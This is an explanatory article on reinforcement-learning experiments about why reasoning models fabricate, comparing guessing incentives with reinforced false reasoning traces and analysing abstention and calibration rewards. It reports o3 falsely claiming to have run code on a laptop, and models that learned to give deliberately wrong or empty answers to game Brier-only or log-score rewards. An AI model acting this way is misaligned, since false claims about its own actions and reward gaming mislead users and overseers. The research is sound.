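# Does rewarding calibration and abstention show that fabrication is guessing? Reinforcement learning experiments on language models

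## What are the two explanations of fabrication in reasoning models?

Fabrication in a language model is a false statement that the model presents as fact, such as an invented answer, a citation to a nonexistent paper, or a claim to have run a program that it did not run. Papers that measure it on sets of questions usually call it hallucination. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates.

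Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write out their working before they answer. Some fabricate more than earlier models, although they are much better at mathematics and programming. Two explanations attribute this to the way developers reward the models. According to the guessing explanation, they fabricate because grading gives a guess at least as high a score as an admission of ignorance. According to the trace-habit explanation, training does not penalise false statements in the working, so the models get into the habit of making them, and the habit spreads to their answers.

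### How training rewards an answer

Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining fits it to a huge body of text and produces a base model, which continues text plausibly. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For reasoning models, a large part of post-training is reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, such as a mathematics problem with a known result. The model writes a response, and a program compares the final answer with the stored one and assigns a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely.

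A response consists of a reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes while working towards its answer, and the answer itself. The reward usually depends on the answer alone. Under binary grading, which *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) describes as prevalent, a correct final answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, including abstention (declining to answer, usually by saying "I don't know").

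Many of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model is trained on the birthday question and writes eight responses. One gives the right date by luck, five give wrong dates and two say "I don't know". The lucky response gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation to get each response's "advantage", which is about +2.65 for the lucky response and about −0.38 for each of the others. The update then makes the lucky response more likely and the others less likely.

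The two abstentions get the same negative advantage as the five wrong dates. In the standard form of GRPO, every word of a response also gets the same advantage. If the lucky response claimed to remember an obituary that never existed before giving its date, the update reinforces that claim along with the date. If all eight responses had missed, every reward would equal the mean, and the question would provide no training signal, either against the wrong dates or in favor of abstaining.

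To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some sense of when it is likely to be wrong. Calibration is the agreement between the confidence a model states and the share of its answers that are correct. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, for example, it rains about 70% of the time. Researchers can also measure calibration using the probabilities a model assigns internally to each possible answer. Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts that show GPT-4's calibration measured this way on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning. At least in that case, the model had a usable signal of its own uncertainty, which post-training degraded.

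### The puzzle of April 2025

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI published a system card, a document of safety tests, for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Among the tests were SimpleQA, about four thousand factual questions with short answers, and PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts. OpenAI (2025) compared the new models with o1, the previous large reasoning model:

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
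|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, fabricated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, fabricated | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, since smaller models have less world knowledge. More surprisingly, o3 fabricated twice as often as o1 on PersonQA despite having more knowledge. OpenAI observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both true and false, and said more research was needed to find the cause.

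The figures suggest that the remark may reflect o3 abstaining less often than o1. If both rows are shares of all the questions, o1 gave neither a correct nor a fabricated answer on 37% of PersonQA, and o3 on only 8%. Most of that remainder is presumably abstention. If so, o3 answered 29 percentage points more of the questions than o1, adding 12 points of correct answers and 17 of fabrications. The share of attempted answers that were correct fell from about 75% to about 64%. This is roughly the pattern expected from a student who stops leaving blanks on an exam. But the card does not break the remainder down, and PersonQA is weak evidence for a large claim. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that the benchmark is internal to OpenAI, knew of no further published details about it, and doubted that the doubling deserved the dozens of headlines it got.

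In the same month, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published tests of a pre-release version of o3 that found a different kind of falsehood, in which the model claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. For example, it told users it had run code on a laptop to get a result, although it had no laptop and, in those tests, no tool for running code.

Transluce offered several hypotheses, two of which matter here. The first concerns outcome-based training. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, a model has no reason to admit that it cannot solve a problem, and a blind guess may be rewarded. The second concerns discarded reasoning traces. OpenAI's reasoning models do not carry the trace from one turn into the next, so when a user asks how the model arrived at an earlier answer, it no longer has the record and must either say that it cannot tell or make up a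 plausible story. These were conjectures, since Transluce was outside OpenAI and could not access or vary o3's training.

Researchers disagree about how general the puzzle is. Li and Ng compared six ordinary models with their reasoning counterparts on three truthfulness benchmarks, and the reasoning models fabricated much more. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) contrast this result with work by Yao and colleagues, who found that supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reduces fabrication, while either stage alone tends to increase it. The survey also cites two studies in which reinforcement learning made models less inclined to abstain, even on questions that have no answer. That finding fits the o3 figures and is the one the guessing explanation relies on most.

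### The guessing explanation

Kalai, Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang posted their paper in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. They make two claims that readers often confuse. They use pretraining to explain why a base model makes errors, and grading to explain why those errors survive everything developers do afterwards.

The pretraining claim is a theorem. Kalai and colleagues imagine a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid: given a plausible statement, say whether it is valid or an error, when half of the examples are valid and half are errors. Any language model can do duty as a classifier for this task. One takes the probability the model gives to a statement and calls the statement valid if the probability exceeds a fixed threshold. A model that cannot separate true statements from false ones in this way will also put probability on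 false ones when it writes. In the version without prompts, the bound is

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. And δ tends to be small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss simply by rescaling its probabilities.

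The remaining term, the misclassification rate, is high for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, which can't be inferred from a person's name. For such facts, the paper shows that a base model's error rate is, up to small corrections, at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, we should expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text has no mistakes.

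A model can still avoid fabrication, because the bound applies only to models that stay calibrated in the sense of δ. A system that looked up a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else would never fabricate, but pretraining does not produce such a system because it would be a poor model of its training text. Some errors are also miscalculations rather than missing facts, such as an unknown birthday. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials out of ten, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and got it right. A reasoning trace can correct a miscalculation, but it cannot supply a birthday that the model never learned.

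Post-training could in principle teach the model to abstain on such questions, but the second claim is that binary grading discourages this. Under binary grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer, because even a wild guess has some chance of earning credit and a blank has none. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two models that know the same things, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The model that always guesses gets the higher score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade responses on a scale of 1 to 10, and its rubric may still rank an abstention below a passable answer that contains fabrications.

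OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini first, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The two models differ in much besides their willingness to abstain, so the comparison doesn't show what made the newer model more careful.

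The argument has a gap between benchmarks and training, because a benchmark measures a finished model without changing it. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed link is that developers want high places on leaderboards and so build models that guess. Reasoning models have a more direct link, since the reward in reinforcement learning is often itself a binary grade, and the theorem about test-takers then applies to the quantity that training maximises. Experiments can test this link directly by changing the reward, but the 2025 preprint reports no such experiment. Its case for the grading claim rests on the proof and the survey of benchmarks.

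As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, a grading rule printed in the question itself. Each question would instruct the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and would state that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (misprinted as 2 in the preprint) and 9 points at 90%. With these penalties, answering raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that negative marking is old. India's JEE and GATE examinations use it, and the American SAT once did. It is less usual to announce the penalty for each question, and to do so in mainstream benchmarks instead of a separate test for fabrication.

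Announcing the penalty matters because how cautious a model should be depends on the penalty, so if it is hidden, no single model can be best for every grader. A model that is told the penalty can adapt to each grader. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration and suggest auditing it by changing the threshold and checking whether the model's answers and errors change as they should. They acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A biography can contain one false date or twenty, and a model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant.

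### The trace-habit explanation

The trace-habit explanation generalises from cases like the worked example above, where the sentence about the imaginary obituary got a share of the reward. A grader that checks only final answers doesn't penalise a false statement in the trace, and whenever the answer happens to be right, the update makes the false statement more likely too. Over many thousands of updates, the model develops a habit of making claims it has no grounds for, such as that it recalls a source or has checked a calculation. Because the same network writes the trace and the answer, one would expect this habit to carry over to the answer, including where a made-up claim earns no points.

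No single source argues for this whole chain, but Li and Ng argue for its first link. They took 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not, read the responses, and traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps. They hypothesize that a reward based only on the final answer does not assess the intermediate steps and so does not correct such errors. They also trained models with credit for truthful steps. The survey by Hu and colleagues gives the same link some support. In controlled synthetic tasks, models reached correct answers through invalid or irrelevant traces, and training on corrupted traces did little harm to performance. If right answers often follow bad reasoning, outcome-based rewards will often reinforce bad reasoning. Transluce's point about discarded traces is a separate account of why a model would invent a story when a user asks what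 it did earlier.

The last link, from trace to answer, is the weakest. The 200 cases show a false step leading to a false answer within one response, but a reasoning model that gets a question wrong will nearly always have a wrong step somewhere in its working. The habit is supposed to work across responses, so that a model with a history of unpunished falsehoods in its traces asserts more falsehoods in its answers generally. Counting error types cannot establish that training generalises in this way. There is also some evidence that answers do not always follow from traces, since Hu and colleagues list answers that contradict the preceding reasoning among the known failures of reasoning models. If a model can disregard its trace's conclusion, it might also not carry the habit of stating falsehoods from its traces into its answers. Much of what is false in a trace is also there only to be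 tried out and rejected.

The mathematical part of Li and Ng supports the trace-habit explanation less than one might expect. They derive three ways in which binary rewards could promote fabrication. When correct answers are rare, the learning signal is usually zero with occasional large jumps, which makes training unstable. To find the rare correct answers, the model must keep sampling widely, which produces more falsehoods. And a model that has become certain of one wrong answer earns the same reward every time, so training does not move it away from that answer. All three are problems of learning from a sparse reward, and none is specific to statements in the trace. The third would persist even if each wrong answer lost a point, because the model's responses would still all earn the same reward.

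In four of the six pairs of models compared, the reasoning model had not gone through the reinforcement learning in question. Its developers had fine-tuned an ordinary model on text written by DeepSeek-R1, including its reasoning traces. These models also fabricated more, although no binary grader had rewarded them for guessing during that stage. Perhaps they learned from the traces to be careless with facts, which would fit the trace-habit explanation. But they may equally have learned R1's readiness to answer everything, in which case they copied R1's guessing.

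o3's story about a laptop is ambiguous in the same way. It at first seems the strongest case for the trace-habit explanation, because a program that checks final answers gives no points for such a story, which makes it hard to explain as an attempt to earn reward. But a model that has learned from thousands of graded questions never to say "I don't know" may also fail to say it when asked about its own past actions, and once the trace is discarded, there is little else it can truthfully say.

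The two explanations can both be true. Binary grading gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score, and the score does not depend on whether the text before the answer is true. Either flaw could produce fabrication without the other, and both may have contributed in a model such as o3, in unknown proportions. A developer can fix the first by giving abstention its own reward and the second by checking the steps of the trace.

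## What would each explanation predict if only the grading changed?

The figures for o1 and o3 cannot show which of the two explanations is right, because the models differ in many ways at once. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, survey 312 papers and company reports and find the same weakness in other comparisons of finished models, where data, rewards and optimisation all change together. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate incentive from capability through the choice of questions, and concluded that proof would need an experiment that changes the reward during training.

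In such an experiment, researchers train copies of one model on the same questions with the same algorithm but grade each copy differently. The simplest change replaces binary grading with a ternary reward, which gives different scores to correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, for example +1, 0 and −1. The error penalty, λ, is the number of points lost for a wrong answer. As with the open rubric of Kalai and colleagues, a model then gains by answering only if its chance of being right exceeds an answer threshold, here λ/(1+λ).

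### The rival predictions

If models fabricate because a wrong guess loses no points, the ternary reward should turn many of their wrong answers into abstentions. Wrong answers should fall most on questions the model is unlikely to get right, such as the birthday of an obscure person, and only slightly on questions it nearly always gets right. They should also fall more as the penalty λ increases. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, answering gains points on average when λ is 1 but loses points when λ is 3.

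If the trace-habit explanation is right, the new reward leaves the main fault in place, because the trace is still ungraded. False statements should therefore persist in traces and in any other ungraded output, such as a list of references or an account of what the model did. Rewarding true steps in the trace should reduce false statements more than changing how the answer is graded.

For the copy that stays on binary grading, the guessing explanation predicts that training will turn abstentions into answers, many of them wrong. The trace-habit explanation predicts more false statements even on questions the model was already answering.

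| Change or measurement | Guessing explanation | Trace-habit explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention earns more than a wrong answer | Wrong answers become abstentions | Wrong answers may fall, but false statements persist in traces |
| Larger error penalty | A larger fall in fabricated answers | Little further change in traces |
| Questions the model rarely gets right | Most of the fall occurs here | Rare successes reinforce the false statements that came with them |
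| Output that no grader checks | Improves if the model learns to admit ignorance generally | Fabrication persists |
| Reward for true steps, with answers still on binary grading | Little change, since guessing still pays | A larger fall than from regrading answers |
| Binary training compared with the starting model | Fewer abstentions, more wrong answers | More false statements, even where the model already answered |

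### A remedy is not a cause

If the ternary reward reduces fabrication, that does not show that a lack of credit for abstaining caused it. An abstention scores higher than a wrong answer whatever the reason for the error, so the reward makes abstention more likely wherever the model's answers tend to be wrong. The model may never have learned the fact, may have copied another model's readiness to answer, or may have become careless in its traces.

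This makes two of the predictions in the table weaker tests of the guessing explanation. Any model that learns to maximise a ternary reward should abstain mainly where it is likely to be wrong, and should abstain more as the penalty rises. If neither happened, that would count against the guessing explanation, but both could happen even if the falsehoods had a cause other than guessing.

Even if Kalai and colleagues are right that errors originate in pretraining, a successful ternary reward may be removing errors that binary grading left in place but did not cause.

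The copy trained with the binary reward gives more direct evidence of a cause. As an invented example, suppose the starting model abstains on 30% of questions, binary training reduces this to 1%, and most of the lost abstentions become wrong answers. Binary training would then have produced fabrications that the starting model did not make, in a comparison that involves no credit for abstaining.

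If fabrication continues after the grading changes, guessing incentives may still have created it, because GRPO can reinforce only the responses that a model samples. If the model never says "I don't know", its groups contain only right and wrong answers, and after GRPO rescales the rewards, the ternary scheme gives exactly the same advantages as the binary one.

### How a grade on the answer reaches the trace

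The main confound is that changing how the answer is graded also changes how the trace is trained. Standard GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that this follows from rewarding only the final output. The algorithm gets information about which responses were better than the others, but not about which sentences made them better.

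Take four invented responses to the birthday question. Three of them contain a false statement in the trace.

| Answer | Trace | Binary reward | Binary advantage | Ternary reward | Ternary advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | Invents an obituary | 1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
| "I don't know" | Truthfully notes that no date comes to mind | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong date | Invents an interview | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
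| Wrong date | Invents an encyclopedia entry | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

Under the binary reward, the group's mean is 0.25 and its standard deviation is about 0.43. Under the ternary reward, the mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.83.

The change affects every trace in the group, although no grader has read the traces. Training now encourages the truthful remark in the second response, which it used to discourage. It discourages the invented interview and the invented encyclopedia entry about one and a half times as strongly as before. The invented obituary keeps most of its credit.

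If fabrication falls when only the grading changes, both explanations can account for it. The model may have stopped guessing because guessing no longer increased its reward. Or the new reward may have reinforced fewer false statements in traces, which weakened the habit of making them and so improved the answers.

The difference between the schemes is sharper when no response is right. With one abstention and three wrong dates, binary grading provides no training signal, whereas the ternary reward gives the abstention an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong date −0.58. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *KARL* that abstention gets a positive advantage in such groups whenever it earns even slightly more than a wrong answer. In the two models they examined, these groups dominated the part of the data that teaches abstention.

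Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the abstention in that group gets an advantage of +1.73 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 points or 10. The size of λ matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In the table above, raising λ from 1 to 3 increases the abstention's advantage from +0.30 to +0.70. A weak response to larger penalties would therefore be poor evidence against the guessing explanation, at least in experiments with standard GRPO.

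Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, measured how much models retain false statements that are rewarded because the final answer is correct. They trained six open models with GRPO on factual questions, extracted a false statement from the trace of each correct response they used, and made it an option in a multiple-choice question. After the update that rewarded the falsehood, the models chose it 4.83 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 0.17 points for unrewarded falsehoods, which came from questions outside the training set.

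On the question set where the researchers could test the effect of retraction, models memorised false statements about as strongly when they retracted them later in the trace as when they let them stand. GRPO reinforces the error along with its retraction, even though a retracted error may be harmless within a single response. Yu and colleagues count such an error as spreading only if later steps reuse it.

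Atmakuru and Goyal also ran a version in which "none of the above" was the correct choice. The models picked it 7.23 points less often after training rewarded the falsehood, with no consistent change for unrewarded falsehoods. So rewarding a false statement in a trace can make a model less likely to abstain when later offered the same falsehood, which makes the two explanations harder to distinguish.

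These results are good evidence for the first step of the trace-habit explanation, that rewarding answers leads to false statements in the trace. They are weaker evidence for the last step, because the models memorised particular false facts, whereas the explanation requires a general readiness to make unsupported claims. The researchers also acknowledge that choosing a falsehood from a list is easier than volunteering it, although the probability the models gave to writing the rewarded falsehoods rose too.

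The effect was strongest on the hardest training questions, perhaps because of how GRPO calculates advantages. The lucky response in the earlier group of eight got an advantage of +2.65; if seven of the eight had been correct, each would have got only +0.38. A false statement in a correct response therefore gets much more credit when correct responses are rare. Both explanations predict more fabrication on hard questions, so a study cannot separate them by difficulty alone.

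Developers can distribute the reward differently. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) have the model state its confidence after its reasoning, give the two parts separate rewards, and mask the updates so that each reward trains only its own part. Li and Ng check the sentences of a trace against evidence and reverse the advantage where it would reinforce a false sentence or discourage a true one. Under their rule, the invented obituary would lose its credit if the evidence contradicted it, even though the date was right.

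But rewarding true steps has its own confound, because it may also discourage guessing. A truthful trace about a birthday the model doesn't know leads naturally to "I don't know". Li and Ng also add the average truthfulness of the steps to the reward for the whole response, so their method changes the overall grade as well as the credit for individual sentences.

### Which controls does a study need?

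Four controls make the results of a changed reward easier to interpret:

1. A binary-reward arm on the same data. Without one, a fall in fabrication could come from the extra training, the choice of questions or a prompt that invites abstention. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, include such an arm, though it gives −1 instead of 0 to everything except a correct answer; GRPO's rescaling makes the two versions equivalent. Yu and colleagues also ask for random assignment of rewards to copies of one starting model and for repeated runs with different random seeds, and they list this as a test that is still missing.

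2. Coverage, the share of questions the model answers, beside accuracy. A model that abstains on everything fabricates no answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 wrong. If training makes it abstain on 40 at random, it gets about 30 wrong, but its selective accuracy (the share correct among the questions it answers) stays at about 50%. If 35 of those 40 are questions it would have got wrong, it makes only 15 errors and its selective accuracy rises to 75%. Fewer wrong answers alone would not distinguish good judgment from indiscriminate silence.

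3. A separate count of falsehoods in the trace. In the experiments by Atmakuru and Goyal, between 27% and 55% of trace sentences contained a false fact, depending on the model and the question set, and a score for final answers misses all of them. The count should be a rate per sentence or per claim, since a model that abstains more may also write less. It also needs a rule for retracted statements, because a trace that corrects itself can be truthful as a whole and still contain false sentences.

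4. Tests outside the training task. A model might learn to say "I don't know" to one style of trivia question and go on inventing things everywhere else. Wei and colleagues train on one question set and test on three others as well, which guards against part of this problem. But all four sets consist of questions with a reference answer, whereas the trace-habit explanation makes its most distinctive prediction about output that no grader checked during training, such as citations and reports of the model's own actions.

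## How do abstention credit and Brier-style rewards make guessing unprofitable?

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of naming the right birthday. Under binary grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, so guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

Developers can change this calculation by scoring wrong answers lower than abstentions, or by having the model state its confidence and scoring that number along with the answer.

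### The answer threshold

Let q be the model's chance of being right. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, then answering is worth on average

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

This is more than 0, the score for abstaining, when q > λ/(1 + λ). In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call λ/(1 + λ) Chow's threshold, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems. The table gives the threshold for several penalties, and the average score for answering at three probabilities of being right.

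| Error penalty λ | Answer threshold | Score at q = 10% | Score at q = 60% | Score at q = 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0% | +0.10 | +0.60 | +0.85 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.80 | +0.20 | +0.70 |
| 4.5 | 82% | −3.95 | −1.20 | +0.18 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.00 | −3.00 | −0.50 |

A penalty of 1 point is enough to deter the birthday guess. Deterring a model that is right 85% of the time takes a penalty of more than 5.7 points. The required penalty grows quickly as the threshold approaches 100%, reaching 99 points at a threshold of 99%.

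If a model follows the rule exactly, it answers only when its chance of being correct is above the threshold, so its selective accuracy is at least as high as the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026) derive this bound in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* and add that it describes idealised behaviour. A trained model may follow the rule imperfectly or misjudge its chances.

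Giving credit for abstention has the same effect as penalising errors. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability q of being correct exceeds t. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show that subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t converts this scheme into an error penalty, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. Half credit for abstaining is therefore equivalent to a ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1 (λ = 1), and 75% credit is equivalent to a penalty of 3. Standard GRPO gives the same advantages under either scheme.

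Developers can also rescale the scores to keep large penalties within bounds. At a threshold of 90%, He and colleagues can multiply the scores of 1, 0 and −9 by 0.1 to get 0.1, 0 and −0.9. A model that maximises its expected score makes the same choices under both sets, but the size of the scores affects training when the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation.

Under a ternary reward, whether a model should answer depends only on whether its estimated chance of being correct is above the threshold. With λ = 1, it should answer at either 51% or 99%, and the reward gives it no incentive to tell the user how confident it is.

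### Scoring the stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write a verbalized confidence, c, after its answer. Their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), uses the reward

correctness − (c − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong answer earns −c².

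| Stated confidence c | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average if q = 10% | Average if q = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 | **0.01** | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | −0.24 | **0.36** |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.63 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.80 | 0.20 |

In both of the last two columns, the best average, in bold, comes from stating the true probability. To prove that this holds in general, weight the two rewards by their probabilities:

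q[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − q)c² = 2qc − c² = q² − (c − q)².

The model controls c, which appears only in the last term. That term is the squared gap between c and q, so it is smallest when c = q. Reporting confidence honestly therefore maximises the expected reward, and overstating or understating it by 20 percentage points lowers that reward by 0.04 points.

If the model states its confidence honestly, the last term is zero and the expected reward is q². Because q² increases with q, the model does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely. If it gives one date a 60% chance and another a 30% chance, the first earns an expected reward of 0.36 and the second 0.09. The calibration term therefore does not reward the model for choosing a worse answer whose probability it can state more exactly. Damani and colleagues prove for RLCR that honest confidence is optimal and that, among honest reports,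 the one with the most likely answer earns the most.

The top and bottom rows of the table also give the ternary reward with λ = 1. A model that could state only 0% or 100% confidence would earn 0 for stating 0%, whether its answer was right or wrong. For stating 100%, it would earn +1 if the answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. RLCR also lets the model state any confidence level in between.

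RLCR still slightly rewards guessing if the model reports its confidence honestly. The 10% guess then earns 0.01 points on average, compared with 0 for "I don't know" at zero confidence. The expected reward is 2qc − c², where q is the chance of being right and c is the stated confidence, so it becomes negative when c is more than twice q. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore does worse than abstaining if it claims more than 20% confidence. The interpretation of RLCR's results also depends on whether a wrong date marked "10% confident" still counts as a fabrication.

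### Why does the reward need a correctness term?

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability of being correct. It is not enough on its own, because it measures only whether the confidence matches the outcome, and the model can influence the outcome by choosing its answer. If the model honestly reports a probability q of being correct, its expected reward from the Brier term alone is −q(1 − q), which is −0.21 for a 30% chance and −0.09 for a 90% chance. If it instead writes a date it knows to be wrong and states zero confidence, it gets 0, the highest score available and more than it can expect from any answer it is unsure of.

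Damani and colleagues tested this by taking a model that already answered well and training it on the Brier term alone. The model learned to produce empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration and 0% accuracy. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, got the same result on four question sets with a smaller model. On the easy problems in one mathematics set, accuracy was 95% after training with a reward for correctness and 0.03% after training with the Brier score alone.

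The collapse happens only if the score also trains the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used a confidence score with no correctness term, but trained only the confidence the model gave after writing its answer. The answer was already fixed, so the model could not improve its score by making its answers worse. Accuracy on the trivia questions in TriviaQA stayed at 63%, while the expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) fell from 0.35 to 0.02.

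If one reward trains both parts, correctness needs enough weight. Call this weight w and leave the Brier term at weight 1. The expected reward with honest confidence is then

wq − q(1 − q) = q(q + w − 1),

which is negative when q is below 1 − w. In that range the model does better with a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence, which earns 0. A correctness weight below 1 therefore creates an answer threshold that the developer did not ask for. With a weight of 0.5, for example, the model gains by giving up on every question it has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. It may give up honestly, and Tan and colleagues did see responses such as "Unknown" with zero confidence. But the reward would be the same for an invented name at zero confidence.

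Tan and colleagues tested the equivalent of this weight by doubling the Brier term. On one question set, the model had to answer from supplied paragraphs after some had been removed. Compared with training for correctness alone, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 43% to 23% on medium ones and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. The relative loss was largest on hard questions, as the formula predicts, because the model's chance of answering correctly is below 50% on more of them. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems but did little harm on an easier set.

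### The trouble with the log score

Another proper scoring rule gives the natural logarithm of the stated confidence c for a right answer and the natural logarithm of 1 − c for a wrong one. It also makes honest confidence optimal, but adding 1 point for correctness doesn't ensure that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. A right answer at a confidence of one in a thousand scores 1 − 6.9 = −5.9 points, while a wrong answer at zero confidence scores 0. The right answer's score falls without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero.

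A model that honestly reports a 10% chance of being correct then expects about −0.23 points. The expected reward stays below 0 until that chance reaches about 65%, so below that level the model scores better by answering wrong on purpose. Giving correctness more weight narrows this range but cannot eliminate it, because the bonus is finite and the possible loss is unlimited.

Damani and colleagues showed this effect with a small task. A process repeatedly picks one of five options with unknown probabilities, and the model sees zero to five past picks and must predict the next one. It can also answer −1, an invalid choice, with zero confidence. The model trained with the log score learned to answer −1 nearly every time, and its accuracy was 0%. The model trained with the Brier score kept making real predictions and got 34.4% right.

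The evidence from realistic questions is mixed. When Damani and colleagues used the log version to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about supplied paragraphs, accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version, and they saw no sign of deliberate errors. Tan and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model on a similar set, and accuracy on the easy questions was 20%, compared with 63% under a reward for correctness alone. Damani and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. Deliberate errors would earn more reward under the formula, but a model may not happen to try them during training.

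Tan and colleagues also found a general test for rewards under which honest confidence is optimal. A model never gains by deliberately answering wrongly if and only if, at confidence close to zero, a right answer scores at least as much as a wrong one.

| Reward | Right answer near c = 0 | Wrong answer near c = 0 | Deliberate error pays when the chance is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier term alone | −1 | 0 | below 100% |
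| Correctness plus doubled Brier term | −1 | 0 | below 50% |
| Correctness plus log score | no lower limit | 0 | below about 65% |
| RLCR | 0 | 0 | never |
| Doubled correctness plus Brier term | 1 | 0 | never |

### Should correctness weigh more than calibration?

RLCR only just passes this test, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. Che and colleagues argue that this is a weakness. Training improves a model in small steps, so it depends on small steps being rewarded. If the stated confidence is held at c, the gain from a slightly better chance of being right is proportional to w − 1 + 2c. With w = 1, as in RLCR, this is 2c, which is zero for a model that states zero confidence. The gain from adjusting the confidence is proportional to q − c, which is also zero if the model is always wrong and states zero confidence. Such a model is at a flat point, where no small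 change in either quantity alone would raise its expected reward.

Suppose this model improves its chance of being right from 0 to 5% but still states zero confidence. RLCR gives it no extra reward. If it also raises its confidence to 5%, it gains 0.0025 points. With a correctness weight of 2, it would gain 0.05 points even if it still stated zero confidence. Che and colleagues therefore recommend a weight above 1 and use 2 in their experiments.

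This does not contradict the theorem of Damani and colleagues, which covers where the reward is highest but not how a model gets there. It is unclear how often the flat point matters in practice, since a model that starts with a fair number of right answers is far from it. Tan and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model with a weight of 1, and at every level of difficulty its accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of what training for correctness alone achieved. Raising the weight as a precaution has little downside, because honest confidence remains optimal.

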